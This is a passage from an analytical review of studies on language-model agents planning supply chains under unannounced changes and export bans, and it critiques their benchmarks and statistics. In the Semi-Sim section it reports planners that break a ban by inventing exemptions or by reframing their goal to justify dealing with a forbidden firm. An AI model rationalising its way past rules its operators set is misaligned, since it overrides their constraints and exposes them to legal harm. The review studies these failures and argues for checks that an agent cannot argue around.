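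These results support the view that planners can fail for want of dynamics, if that includes knowing the dynamics but failing to apply them. Giving the agents data on current inventory and goods in the pipeline helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse, while training reduced the effect without giving them any extra information during play. Researchers can't tell from orders and costs alone whether the untrained agents didn't understand the delay or understood it and failed to use it. They would also need the agents' forecasts of their own stock.

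### One broken assumption

Command-line tasks test more cleanly whether planners miss changes, because language models have already learned a great deal about how command lines behave. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could already do and changed one thing about the computer. Their system, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), uses GPT-5.5 to prepare each change.

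1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI discards the task if every attempt fails.
2. The model examines the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as that a certain folder accepts new files.
3. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false. A change may affect what the agent can observe, which tools it has, what it may do or how the computer responds.
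4. It makes the change and writes a new solution. The new solution must pass the task's original tests, and the old solution must now fail them.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, and the successful ones must deal with the change without cheating.

The goal and the tests stay the same, the task remains solvable, and the agent's instructions don't mention the change. In one task, the agent has to count the errors and warnings in some log files. AGNI changed the way the files store text, so that an ordinary search found nothing and displayed no error message. A GPT-5.4-mini agent and a GPT-5.5 agent both treated the zero counts as suspicious. The GPT-5.4-mini agent examined the raw data and converted the text, but the GPT-5.5 agent repeated the search and reported that there were no errors.

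The table gives success rates on the largest of the three test sets, which has 140 pairs of tasks. Each agent attempted every version of a task five times.

| Language model | Original task | Changed task | Adaptation gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 |
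| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 |
| Average | 84.1% | 53.4% | 30.7 |

On the other two sets, average success fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the original tasks but 13 points worse on the changed ones.

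The gap measures what happens when an assumption that matters turns out to be false, but not how often that happens, because AGNI discards every change that leaves the old solution working. Using GPT-5.5 to build the tests could also affect its own score. AGNI aims its changes at GPT-5.5's habits, which could lower the score, but keeps only tasks that GPT-5.5 can solve, which could raise it.

#### Telling the agent

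Singh and colleagues then added an exact description of the change to the agent's instructions, without advice on how to respond. This recovered 71.7% of the adaptation gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed, but the rest remained even when the agents were told.

GPT-5.5 also labelled how far each attempt at a changed task got. An agent counts as recognising the change if it treats a result as unexpected, diagnosing it if it identifies the cause, and revising its approach if it finds a way past the obstacle.

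| Share of attempts | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the approach | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Singh and colleagues emphasise that recognition doesn't explain why some models adapt better than others, and GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised changes about equally often. GPT-5.5 missed the change in about 19% of attempts and recognised it without revising in only another 3%. For Grok-4.20, the figures were 20% and 33%. Missing the change is therefore still GPT-5.5's main failure, while Grok-4.20 often notices that something is wrong but can't work out what to do. A GPT-5.5 judge assigned these labels, and it may favour reasoning like its own.

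Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 41% of attempts, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. The models in AutumnBench similarly kept using rules that new observations had contradicted. Diagnosing the obstacle also seems to matter even when a model finds a way past it. Among attempts where Grok-4.20 found a way past, 64% succeeded if it had diagnosed the obstacle and 20% if it had not. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 96% and 68%.

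More reasoning between actions helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and reduced its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort.

#### Training for change

Singh and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with several methods. One of them, ECHO, also trains the model to predict what the computer will print next, which amounts to learning the dynamics. The last column shows success on the changed tasks divided by success on the original ones.

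| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO on original tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| ECHO on original tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
| GRPO on original tasks and changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| GRPO on both versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| The same, with a stated purpose for each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

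Practice on unchanged tasks made the model better at those tasks but no more adaptable. With ECHO, which taught it the dynamics of the familiar environment, the model kept about twice as much of its success after a change, though the gap in percentage points between unchanged and changed tasks remained large. Practice with changed tasks helped more, especially when the agent had to state whether each action was meant to execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify.

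This improvement may partly depend on the kind of task. On a second test set, training on both versions of each task raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7% to 5.0%. Rewarding the outward signs of adaptation also worked poorly. With one such reward, the agent labelled an action as diagnosis or revision soon after 88% of failures, up from 32%, but more of its commands failed and its success on changed tasks dropped from 37.9% to 25.1%.

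### Rules that change midway

AGNI's changes are made before the agent starts work, so the agent's false assumption comes from earlier training. A factory's planner, by contrast, has spent months watching the old supplier deliver. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 256 short jobs in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing.

In each job, the agent handles 12 batches of 8 cases. Eight numbers describe each case, and the agent chooses among four responses, from the mildest to the strongest. A hidden rule determines which response is best. The rule may add up several of the numbers, require all of a set of conditions, require at least one of them, or check them in order of priority. Before each batch, the agent can invent test cases and see how every response would score. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without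 notice. The new rule replaces one of the numbers the old rule used with a different one, and it reverses the effect of a second number.

The main score is calibrated accuracy:

CA = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Here p is the average quality of the agent's choices, on a scale from the worst available response to the best, and b is the average quality of random choices, so random choice scores 0% and perfect choice scores 100%. Of the eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 67.3%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 61.9% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 52.9%. The other five scored between 8% and 38%. GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on ARC-AGI-3, was not one of the eight.

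Wang and colleagues then varied the test to find out what made it difficult. Normally, an agent's finished cases disappear from its log, leaving only its scores and its own test cases. In one variant, the finished cases stayed in the log as extra evidence.

| Variant | Average effect on calibrated accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| The rule never changes | +6.2 |
| Finished cases stay in the log | +9.4 |
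| The agent must run tests before every batch | −2.0 |

On average, the agents gained more from extra evidence than from a rule that stayed fixed. Even so, the change badly hurt agents that had learned something. Six models were clearly better than chance before the change, and their accuracy dropped by an average of 26.9 points in the next batch. In the last two batches, they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

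The averages combine very different results from individual models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7 points when the rule stayed fixed, so much of its trouble came from missing the change. GPT-6 Sol gained almost nothing and scored only a little over 60% even in a stable environment, so its main difficulty was learning the rule in the first place. The weakest models also gained less than a point, because they had learned too little for the change to make much difference.

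Requiring agents to run tests raised the average number of different test cases from 33.9 to 53.8, but accuracy fell slightly. The 33.9 figure matches the average for the six lower-scoring models, so this comparison probably leaves out Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Sol. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents chose uninformative tests, but didn't measure test quality directly.

Repeating an old test was more useful, because a different result shows that the rule has changed. For a given model, the agent identified the change better in jobs where it repeated more of its earlier tests (the correlation was 0.37). In the factory, the equivalent is asking the supplier to reconfirm a delivery date. Without such checks, extra evidence can mislead. Qwen3.8-27B did worse when finished cases stayed in its log, and it also cut back its own testing more than any other model did. It may have relied on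 cases from before the change.

The researchers asked each agent to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. In 36% of the jobs they could assess, the two descriptions were identical. Agents were better at noticing that a different number now mattered than that a familiar one had reversed its effect. For a buyer, export controls could cause both kinds of change. The supplier's country may now determine whether parts arrive, though it never mattered before. The effect of order size may also reverse, because a large order that used to get faster service may now trigger an official review and arrive later.

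In Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game, the agent has to collect three keys and reach a door while it sees only part of the grid, some of what it sees is false, and its movements become less reliable. The best result was Gemini 3 Pro's, which won 50% of its games on the smallest grid. This is a reasonable warning about difficult conditions, but it doesn't show whether agents lost because they missed changes or because they planned poorly. On that grid, GPT-5 mini's wins took 23 steps on average and the first shift in the "weather" came at step 25, so many of its wins must have come before the shift.

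The researchers also tested one difficulty at a time, but they ran only five games at each setting, so a single game changes the result by 20 percentage points. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the software moved it to another part of the grid every 10 steps. It may have benefited from seeing more of the grid, or it may have been lucky.

### What the notice of a ban leaves out

Governments publish export bans, so AGNI's tests with a description of the change are a closer comparison than its tests without one. They suggest that a planner that receives the notice should avoid most of the loss from false assumptions, but that some loss will remain. For a factory, the Beer Game offers a plausible reason, since a planner can know that deliveries have stopped and still handle the delay badly.

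A ban notice, however, is unlikely to recover 71.7% of the loss from a ban. AGNI's descriptions cover the whole change, while a notice covers only the legal change and omits knock-on effects, such as other buyers competing for the substitute's parts or a second government preparing its own ban. The planner isn't told about these effects, much like AGNI's uninformed agents or the agents in AdaExploreBench.

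If other buyers absorb half of the substitute's capacity, the factory's total falls to 420 parts. Even if qualification starts in week 1, the first short delivery doesn't arrive until week 7. If a second substitute also needs six weeks of qualification, starting that in week 7 would bring no parts until week 13. To get even one week's delivery within the ten weeks, the factory would have to start qualifying the second substitute by week 4, three weeks before the shortage becomes visible.

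The planner therefore has to look for changes before they do damage, rather than wait for a bad result, which is how most of AGNI's agents discovered a change. For instance, it can ask the substitute every week to reconfirm its capacity. This takes little effort and repeats an old test, and repeating old tests was associated with better recognition in AdaExploreBench. A world model or simulator can show which assumptions are worth rechecking, but not whether they still hold.

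### From command lines to supply chains

Command-line tasks probably make recovery look too easy. An agent can try a command, see it fail within seconds and try another, for up to 32 turns. The factory may wait weeks for the result of an order, and a wrong guess uses up money and time. AGNI also guarantees that the original goal is still achievable. Under the ban, the factory can't get back to 1,000 parts, so its planner has to infer that the old target is out of reach and find the least bad plan.

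The comparison could also understate how well planners would do in business. AGNI selects changes that make the usual solution fail, and its agents work without help. A factory has buyers, engineers and lawyers who read the news, and they may notice a change the planner misses.

AdaExploreBench is closer to trade in one respect, because its agents must abandon a rule they have learned from experience. But a bad choice lowers the score only for that case and doesn't affect the next one, so the test has no equivalent of a warehouse left empty by an earlier bad choice. Strictly speaking, it tests whether agents can learn rewards, not dynamics. Its agents can also run many experiments without penalty.

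The Beer Game has stocks and delays, but its only shock is a rise in customer demand, not a government stopping a shipment. The findings that carry over best from these studies are therefore that planners can mishandle a delay when nothing has changed, and that they can miss a change when the task is otherwise well within their ability. The effect sizes are a poor guide to what either failure would cost a factory.

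### An experiment to separate the causes

A supply-chain simulation could vary both possible causes in the same task. Some planners would get the notice of the ban, some a simulator, some both and some neither. The simulator should start with the pre-ban figures and let the planner edit them, because a simulator that already showed no deliveries from the old supplier would reveal the ban.

| | No simulator | Editable simulator with pre-ban figures |
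|---|---|---|
| No notice | The starting point for comparison | Helps only if the planner notices missing deliveries and corrects the figures |
| Notice of the ban | The gain over the starting point is the cost of missing the change | Any further gain is the cost of handling the dynamics badly |

Before every decision, the planner should also forecast deliveries and stock for each coming week. A forecast of 100 parts from the old supplier would show that the planner had missed the change or failed to act on the notice. A correct forecast of deliveries but a wrong one of stock would suggest that it had misunderstood the dynamics. If both forecasts were right and the planner still did nothing, the failure would be closer to the "decision paralysis" that Luo describes in Semi-Sim, a simulated chip supply chain.

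Half of the runs should include a knock-on effect, such as the substitute losing half its capacity in week 3, with and without a message about it. This would show how much a notice still helps when it is incomplete. The experiment also needs cases where starting qualification at once is a mistake, for example because it takes twelve weeks and the factory will close the line after ten. Otherwise, a planner that always recommends immediate action would score well without understanding the delay.

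Each condition would need many runs because of agent bullwhip. If output varied between runs as much as costs did for the untrained Qwen-3 4B, comparing two conditions with 30 runs each would leave a margin of error of about 13%. For the factory, that is about 70 parts, enough to hide the effect of a one-week delay.

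## The direct test: a simulated chip supply chain under an export ban

Nobody has run an experiment that varies both how much notice planners get of a ban and the planner's model of the supply chain. The nearest work is a pair of 2026 papers by Jia Luo of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, one from April and one for an ICML workshop in June. Luo built a simulated semiconductor supply chain called Semi-Sim and a planner for it called ReflectiChain, which combines a language model with a learned world model. In both papers, Luo claims that the world model closes the grounding gap, but the April and June results are hard to reconcile.

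### Semi-Sim

Semi-Sim is a network of firms that buy, make and ship chips. April's prototype had six firms. In June, Luo used three suppliers, two manufacturers, two distributors and three retailers, with about 30 links between them. At each step, a firm's inventory I and cash C change as follows:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ + bought − shipped

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ + sale price × shipped − purchase price × bought + Γ, if the firm broke a rule

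Γ is the short-term profit from breaking a rule. It makes cheating tempting, as it often is in real trade, but it also means a planner can end with more cash because it cheated.

Risk spreads from firm to firm through the network. In June's version, each firm keeps 90% of its risk from one step to the next and takes on more from any supplier whose risk exceeds 0.3. An episode lasts 30 steps, with a 15% chance of a disturbance at each step. Two to four rules, chosen from ten templates, apply in each episode. One template forbids all dealings with a certain firm, another permits only certified links, and others cap carbon emissions or require a minimum stock.

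In Luo's example of the problem, a ban closes the certified link between a manufacturer and a distributor. A language model working alone proposes shipping straight from a supplier to another distributor, over an uncertified link with no capacity. A reinforcement-learning program, which cannot read the ban, keeps using the closed link.

### How ReflectiChain chooses an action

June's version works in five steps:

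1. The language model proposes several actions, usually three. Its prompt contains the rules, the state of the firms and links, and a five-step forecast from the world model.
2. A hand-written feasibility check tests whether each action ships more than the source has in stock, exceeds a link's capacity or uses an inactive link. An action that fails gets a rating of zero.
3. The language model rates the other actions, and the world model predicts the reward of each from a five-step rollout.
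4. The planner takes the action with the highest joint score.
5. After acting, it looks back over three steps and adjusts the language model's weights.

The joint score of an action is

0.6 × (the language model's rating, or zero if the check fails) + 0.4 × (the world model's predicted reward)

The world model encodes each of the ten firms together with its links, averages the encodings, and reduces the average to six numbers representing inventory, congestion, demand pressure, carbon, stockout risk and constraint tension. Luo trained it to predict rewards and changes of state on recorded runs of Semi-Sim. The language model doesn't train inside the world model, unlike a Dreamer agent's actor.

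The weight updates use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the language model's original ones unchanged. An update makes actions that earned more reward more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A three-step window suits decisions whose benefits come quickly. If a step were a week, the six-week qualification in the factory example would earn nothing within the window, and the planner would learn only that it costs money. The five-step rollout would miss the benefit too, and the published score includes no estimate of what happens after the rollout. One of the four language models in June was GPT-4o-mini, whose weights OpenAI hasn't released, and Luo doesn't explain how the updates worked for it.

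### April: planners that stop

April's main comparison set ReflectiChain against two small language models working alone.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | InternLM2.5-7B | ReflectiChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operability ratio | 13.3% | 26.7% | 88.5% |
| Compliance, out of 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.4 |
| Total cash | 410,125 | 547,650 | 894,320 |
| Average risk, out of 100 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 35.2 |
| Bullwhip index (ideal 1 to 1.5) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.15 |

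The operability ratio seems to be the share of the run in which the supply chain keeps working, although the metrics appendix gives no formula. The small models obeyed every rule but almost stopped trading. Luo calls this decision paralysis, meaning that the model understands the ban and responds by halting operations, which avoids violations but eventually ruins the firm. The near-zero bullwhip index fits this account, since a firm that orders nothing has no swings in its orders.

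The exact figures may be unreliable. April's tables give no measure of variation between runs. The two low operability ratios equal 2/15 and 4/15, so they could come from as few as 15 observations, but 88.5% isn't a whole number of fifteenths and must come from a different count. ReflectiChain also broke some rules, and because violations earn cash through Γ, they may account for part of its extra cash. The third competitor, a reinforcement-learning method called PPO, scored zero for cash, compliance and operability. PPO couldn't read the rules, so its failure is weak evidence of how well a numerical planner would do if someone entered the ban for it.

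Luo reports in the abstract that ReflectiChain improved average step reward by 250% over the strongest language-model baselines, but the table of baselines contains no step rewards. The only figures that yield such a number are in the ablation study, where Luo removed parts of ReflectiChain one at a time. The full system earned 0.184 per step, 254% more than the 0.052 earned by the version without a world model. If the 250% comes from these figures, the improvement is over ReflectiChain without its world model rather than over the baselines. ReflectiChain's cash was 63% higher than that of the better of the two baselines.

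Luo also describes one decision in detail. At the start of an episode with a severe export ban, the language model proposed three strategies and rated each 85. The world model predicted a reward of −0.096 for one of them because of a build-up of inventory, and the planner chose another, "introduce market variation mechanisms". The forecast did separate plans that the language model had rated equally. But the chosen strategy specifies neither a quantity nor a date, so it's unclear how a world model could compute the resulting inventory.

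### June: consistent reasons and a low task score

June's comparison included stronger competitors: the ReAct loop; ReflAct, which adds a prompt to compare the current state with the goal; and a tree-search planner that explores five branches before acting. The table gives results with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model, averaged over five random seeds.

| Planner | Task score | Compliance | Rationale consistency |
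|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.20 | 60.7% | not applicable |
| Direct prompting | 2.11 | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| ReAct | 7.48 | 79.0% | 52.3% |
| ReflAct | 8.12 | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Tree search | 9.15 | 82.1% | 70.1% |
| ReflectiChain | 1.85 | 84.3% | 88.5% |

Luo's main result is a 33% improvement in rationale consistency over ReflAct. The improvement over tree search, the best competitor on this measure, is 26%. Luo measured consistency using DeBERTa, a small language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Because the score covers only the planner's written reasons, it can't show that the grounding gap has closed, although consistent reasons are useful to an auditor.

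The task score is a closer measure of what a plan yields, and on it ReflectiChain did slightly worse than direct prompting and 80% worse than tree search. Its compliance was 2.2 percentage points higher than tree search's, but that difference may be due to chance. Both planners' compliance varied by about 2.5 points between seeds, so with five seeds each and independent runs, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.6 points.

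In a figure caption, Luo explains the low task score as "by design (α > β)". α is the 0.6 weight on the language model's rating, and β is the 0.4 weight on the predicted reward. Luo describes the larger α as putting compliance first. This may explain the low score, but several things count against it.

How much a term affects the joint score depends on both its weight and how much it varies between candidates. In April the language model's ratings clustered between 92 and 95, and the joint score was almost a linear function of the world model's prediction. With June's weights, a three-point spread in the ratings would change the joint score by at most 1.8. The predicted reward could change it more or less than that, depending on the reward's scale, which the published formula doesn't give. If the rewards are as small as the −0.096 in April's example, one extra point from the language model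 would outweigh them, and the world model would do little except break ties. If Luo rescaled the rewards, they could affect the score more than the ratings do, despite their smaller weight.

Tree search came within 2.2 points of ReflectiChain's compliance with nearly five times the task score, so high compliance does not require giving up this much task performance. A simple test would be to repeat the experiment with the weights reversed, but neither paper includes it.

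The prompt could be a simpler cause. ReflectiChain's prompt includes a statement that compliance matters more than profit and that violations compound. The competitors' prompts, as printed, contain no such line, though the text printed for ReflAct is added to a longer prompt that may include one. Such an instruction could raise compliance and lower output without any world model.

In the abstract on the workshop's website, Luo claims a "Pareto-optimal balance" of compliance, resilience and profitability. A planner is Pareto-optimal if no other does better on one measure without doing worse on another. ReflectiChain has the highest compliance in the table, so it is Pareto-optimal on task score and compliance, but so is tree search. The abstract also reports that the system kept 82.3% operability under extreme pressure, but without operability ratios for the competing planners, there is nothing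 to compare that figure with.

### From stopping to arguing

The language models without a world model followed the rules and stopped working in April, but in June they kept working and generated justifications for breaking the rules. Luo describes two ways they did this, using an episode in which a channel is blocked and the rules forbid access to a firm called Node C.

In exception injection, the planner invents an exemption from the rules. ReAct's output justified dealing with Node C by claiming that the blocked channel had created an emergency. In goal drift, the planner changes what it treats as its purpose. ReflAct's output acknowledged that access to Node C broke the rule, but put the "ultimate goal" of avoiding a wider failure first. With direct prompting, the model simply lost track of the rules after about five steps.

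Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM2.5-7B, so differences between models can't fully explain why the failures differed. But Luo changed the network, the rules and the prompts between April and June, and June's full table covers only DeepSeek-V3.2. Prompts that ask for more reasoning may just lead a model to produce more arguments for the action it was already likely to choose. Which failure appears seems to depend at least as much on the set-up as on the lack of a world model.

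The two failures need different remedies. For a paralysed planner, a rollout can predict the consequences of waiting. A planner that argues for an exemption may already have an accurate forecast, since using Node C probably would keep the chips moving. A better world model would only confirm that forecast, so stopping this planner requires a check that its arguments can't override.

ReflectiChain's own check covers only stock, capacity and whether a link is active, while most of Luo's rules concern other things, such as certification, emissions or the share of purchases from one supplier. These rules are precise enough to write as code. A program that rejected every action involving Node C would always enforce the ban on it, as long as the actions listed their counterparties accurately. ReflectiChain's 84.3% compliance would be unacceptable under real export controls, where a single breach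 can bring prosecution.

### What the ablations credit

| Part removed | April: reward per step (0.184 for the full system) | June |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.052 | Cash falls by 49% |
| Learning from past steps | 0.112 | Compliance falls by 12.8 points |
| Language model's own reflection | −0.045 | Not reported |
| Feasibility check | Not reported | Compliance falls by 15.8 points, to 68.5% |
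| Limit on weight changes | Not reported | Variance rises by 81% |

Removing the world model roughly halved cash in June and cut the reward per step by 72% in April. But the largest drop in April came from removing the language model's own reflection, which turned the reward negative. These results support the view that a language model can reason about consequences itself as much as the view that it needs a separate world model.

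Removing the feasibility check, a few lines of hand-written code, cut ReflectiChain's compliance to 68.5%, almost exactly the rate for direct prompting, even though the world model was still in place. The check thus accounts for nearly all of the difference in compliance between the full system and direct prompting. The ablations used a separate set of runs, so the match may be partly luck. They also don't test a language model with only the check, a comparison a firm would want before paying for anything more.

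Another of Luo's tests varied the number of actions the planner proposed. With only one candidate, the joint score can't affect the choice. Going from one candidate to three improved performance by 38.6%, and going on to seven added little. Going back from three candidates to one would lower performance by 28%, much less than the 49% loss of cash without the world model. The two tests may use different measures. If they don't, the world model must also help in some way other than ranking candidates, probably through the forecast in the prompt. One sample forecast shows carbon emissions exceeding their cap in five steps. Such a warning could improve the planner's proposals even if the numbers behind it were rough.

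### One banned link and six numbers

An export ban may close one of 30 links. The analysis below uses the published equations to assess whether the world model can detect this change, but the code may give the model more information than the equations show.

The six-number state z is

zₜ = W × (h₁ + … + h₁₀) / 10

where hᵢ is the encoding of firm i and its links, and W is a learned matrix. Closing the link between manufacturer M1 and distributor D1 would change the encodings of those firms and, to a lesser extent, their neighbours. If it changed two encodings by an amount d each, the average would change by d/5. So the state can register that something has happened, perhaps as a rise in "constraint tension". Which link has closed is another matter. A ban on shipments from M1 to the other distributor, D2, would have nearly the same effect on the average if the distributors were similar. Six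 numbers could in principle encode every pattern of open and closed links, but only with a precision that training has no obvious reason to produce.

The next step loses more detail. The published dynamics are

zₜ₊₁ = GELU( zₜ + Mzₜ + Δz(aₜ) )

where M is a learned matrix, Δz is the effect of the action, and GELU is a function common in neural networks that shrinks small positive numbers and pushes negative ones towards zero. Luo gives examples of Δz by type of action. A transfer over an uncertified link raises tension by 0.3, production raises inventory by 0.8 and carbon by 0.2, and waiting lowers congestion by 0.05. If the effect depends only on the type, two certified transfers over different links have the same Δz, hence the same predicted state and reward. The world model then can't prefer the open route to the closed one. That choice falls to the feasibility check, which tests the link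 directly, or to the language model, whose prompt lists disrupted links by name.

The transition equation doesn't guarantee the physical conservation that Luo attributes to the world model, meaning that goods don't appear or vanish. With M at zero and the planner waiting, GELU alone would shrink an inventory of 0.5 to 0.04 over five steps, so M has to learn to cancel the loss. The explicit guarantee comes from the hand-written check, which prevents a firm from shipping stock it doesn't have. An ordinary spreadsheet would track the factory's stock balance more reliably.

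The six numbers may still be good enough to predict that a network under strain will run short if the planner keeps waiting, which is the information a planner needs when it is failing to act. But they are badly suited to choosing a substitute route, because that choice depends on one link.

### Weak competitors and a circular judge

In April, ReflectiChain was compared with two general models from an earlier generation, each with seven billion parameters. Newer models can perform much better on supply-chain tasks. In the Beer Game, Long and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut total costs by 70%, while many earlier models had costs ten times those of human teams. Their best model was small, so size alone doesn't determine performance. Still, replacing the two weak models with stronger ones could by itself close the gap with ReflectiChain. The June comparison used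 DeepSeek-V3.2, which is a stronger test, and ReflectiChain's advantage on the task disappeared.

All the data are synthetic, because real semiconductor supply data are proprietary. June's data set has 3,000 recorded runs, 2,000 disturbance scenarios and 500 runs with several agents. At 30 steps a run, the 3,000 runs contain 90,000 steps, far more than the factory's own records could supply. The world model could learn from many disturbances of the kinds that Semi-Sim produces. A ban drawn from the same templates would therefore resemble the model's training data, even though the simulated firms don't expect it. Luo doesn't report a test on a kind of disturbance that was missing from training.

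Luo acknowledges that the evaluation is circular. The language model that rates the plans belongs to the same family as the adversary that attacks the network, so both may miss the same weaknesses. When they do, the attacks won't expose the rating model's error. The feasibility check reduces the problem for stock, capacity and closed links, but a language model still judges everything the check doesn't cover.

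The most surprising claim from June is that moderate pressure makes ReflectiChain perform better. Cash rose from $1.02 million to $1.43 million as the pressure setting increased from 0.3 to 0.5, a result Luo calls anti-fragile. The planner may have found strategies it would otherwise have missed, and the simulator may also generate more cash when supplies are disrupted, for example through Γ. Running the other planners at the same settings would help distinguish these explanations, since a simulator effect should benefit them too.

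### A simulation without a learned model

*Bounded Rationality and Resilience in Global Rare Earth Supply Chains* provides a partial check from outside Luo's work. It also simulates export restrictions, cutting China's rare-earth exports to the United States and Japan by 15%, 30% and 50%. Language-model agents represent five countries for eight quarterly rounds, on trade networks from 2011, 2018 and 2023. The study compares these agents with others that follow fixed rules, choose greedily or act at random.

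The language-model agents were no better than fixed rules at preventing shortages. On the 2011 network with a 50% cut, the average supply gap was 6.9% with language models, 6.2% with fixed rules and only 2.5% with random choices. On the two later networks, language models and fixed rules both kept the gap close to zero, but the language models scored much better on a ratio of results to cost.

Decision paralysis couldn't appear here, because none of the six permitted actions is to wait. Another is "gray transshipment", or moving goods through a third country, so breaking the rules was one of the permitted options. The results are also less independent than they look, because the study stores the model's answers and reuses them. Each combination of conditions has 28 runs, for a total of 252 runs with language models. Even if only one country decided in each round, these runs would need 2,016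 decisions, but the study reports 480 calls to the model. Reused answers can't show how much the agents' decisions would vary.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies holds the language model fixed while changing only the help it gets. A fair test would compare four arrangements, using the same frontier model and giving it the same notice, ledger and quotations in each.

| Arrangement | What it adds | What an improvement would show |
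|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Nothing | The starting point |
| Rule check | Code that rejects impossible or forbidden actions and gives the reason | The model was making errors in single steps |
| Written simulator | The rule check and an editable program that calculates stock and cash for each week | The model was miscalculating delays and quantities |
| Learned world model | The rule check and a model trained on recorded runs | Learned forecasts are accurate enough to help under new rules |

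Both forecasting arrangements include the rule check, so any further gain must come from the forecasts. All four arrangements should have the same prompt about profit and compliance, number of candidate plans and reasoning budget. The main comparison should exclude weight updates, since they would mix learning from experience with the effect of forecasting. A useful control would give the model a forecast from another run. If this also improved the plans, the benefit would come from prompting the model to think ahead.

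A frontier model may not use a simulator well even when the simulator is perfect. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. The tasks were navigation, robot manipulation and two grid puzzles. With the copy, six models did worse on average, one stayed the same, and GPT-5's success rate rose only from 47% to 48%. GPT-5 used the copy in about a fifth of cases. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly all of them, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Forcing the models to simulate made the results worse. The models often got stuck in loops of replanning, or tested a single guess instead of comparing alternatives.

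ReflectiChain avoids part of this problem because its software runs the rollouts and adds up the scores without needing a request from the language model. The comparison should therefore include one method in which the language model controls when to simulate and another in which software simulates every candidate. The researchers should also record each forecast and whether the plan changed after it. Otherwise, a poor result could mean either that the world model was bad or that it was good but the planner didn't use its forecasts.

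Semi-Sim is itself a written model, so giving a planner a copy of its equations would be unfair, because the planner would in effect have the answers. People who did not write Semi-Sim should write the planner's simulator, using only documents that a firm would have and finishing before they see the test shocks. Their mistakes would then affect the planner's results, as they would in a real firm. The learned model should have a realistic amount of data, perhaps a few hundred orders from the firm and a larger set from other firms.

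The training runs have to leave out whole kinds of shock so that the test shocks are unseen. The learned model could train on breakdowns, late deliveries and price rises, and then be tested on a total export ban, a licence with a monthly quota, or a ban that also covers goods passing through a third country. As in the experiment on missed changes, the right choice in some cases should be to do nothing. Code should count violations, and the cash total should exclude any profit from them.

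*Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) could serve as a platform for this test. It describes a simulated electronics factory in which researchers can replay a recorded history up to a chosen week and then continue it with different decisions. Each arrangement could take over the same factory on the day of the ban and face the same later demand. The software also includes optimisation programs for comparison, some limited to the information a planner would have and one with access to future events.

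One of its small examples already has the outline of an announced ban. A factory must deliver 40 monitors over ten weeks but can't buy chips in weeks 3 to 6. When the planning programs learned of this only in week 3, all three delivered 24 monitors on time and earned 919. With notice in week 1, the results depended on the program:

| Planning program | On-time deliveries with notice | Profit with notice |
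|---|---|---|
| Rolling plan | 28 | 1,131 |
| Rolling plan with buffer stock | 40 | 1,732 |
| Plan for all ten weeks | 40 | 1,766 |

The same notice of the ban was worth 212 to one program and 847 to another. Knowing about the ban gave a planner only a small part of the benefit unless it could also work out how much to stock. Both programs are optimisers in a very simple factory, but a language-model planner faces the same calculation.

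Wodecki and colleagues also tried a team of language-model agents, using OpenAI's gpt-6.1-terra at low reasoning effort, in a larger factory with an announced chip shortage. In two runs of the same world, the team made a profit of 203,627 in one and a loss of 7,945 in the other. A rolling optimisation program earned 179,459. The researchers rightly do not rank the planners on these results. The platform would also need changes before it could test an export ban. Its shortages are physical disruptions with no legal text to interpret, and its data are synthetic. Every planner also has access to a feasibility check, which the experimenters would have to withhold from the model working alone.

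The gap between those two runs implies a standard deviation of about 150,000, although an estimate from two runs is very uncertain. If that estimate is right, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 100,000 between two arrangements would require about 35 runs of each, and a difference of 50,000 would require about 140. With three model calls a week for 52 weeks, running all four arrangements 140 times each would take nearly 90,000 calls.

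## Why a model learned before the shock can mislead after it

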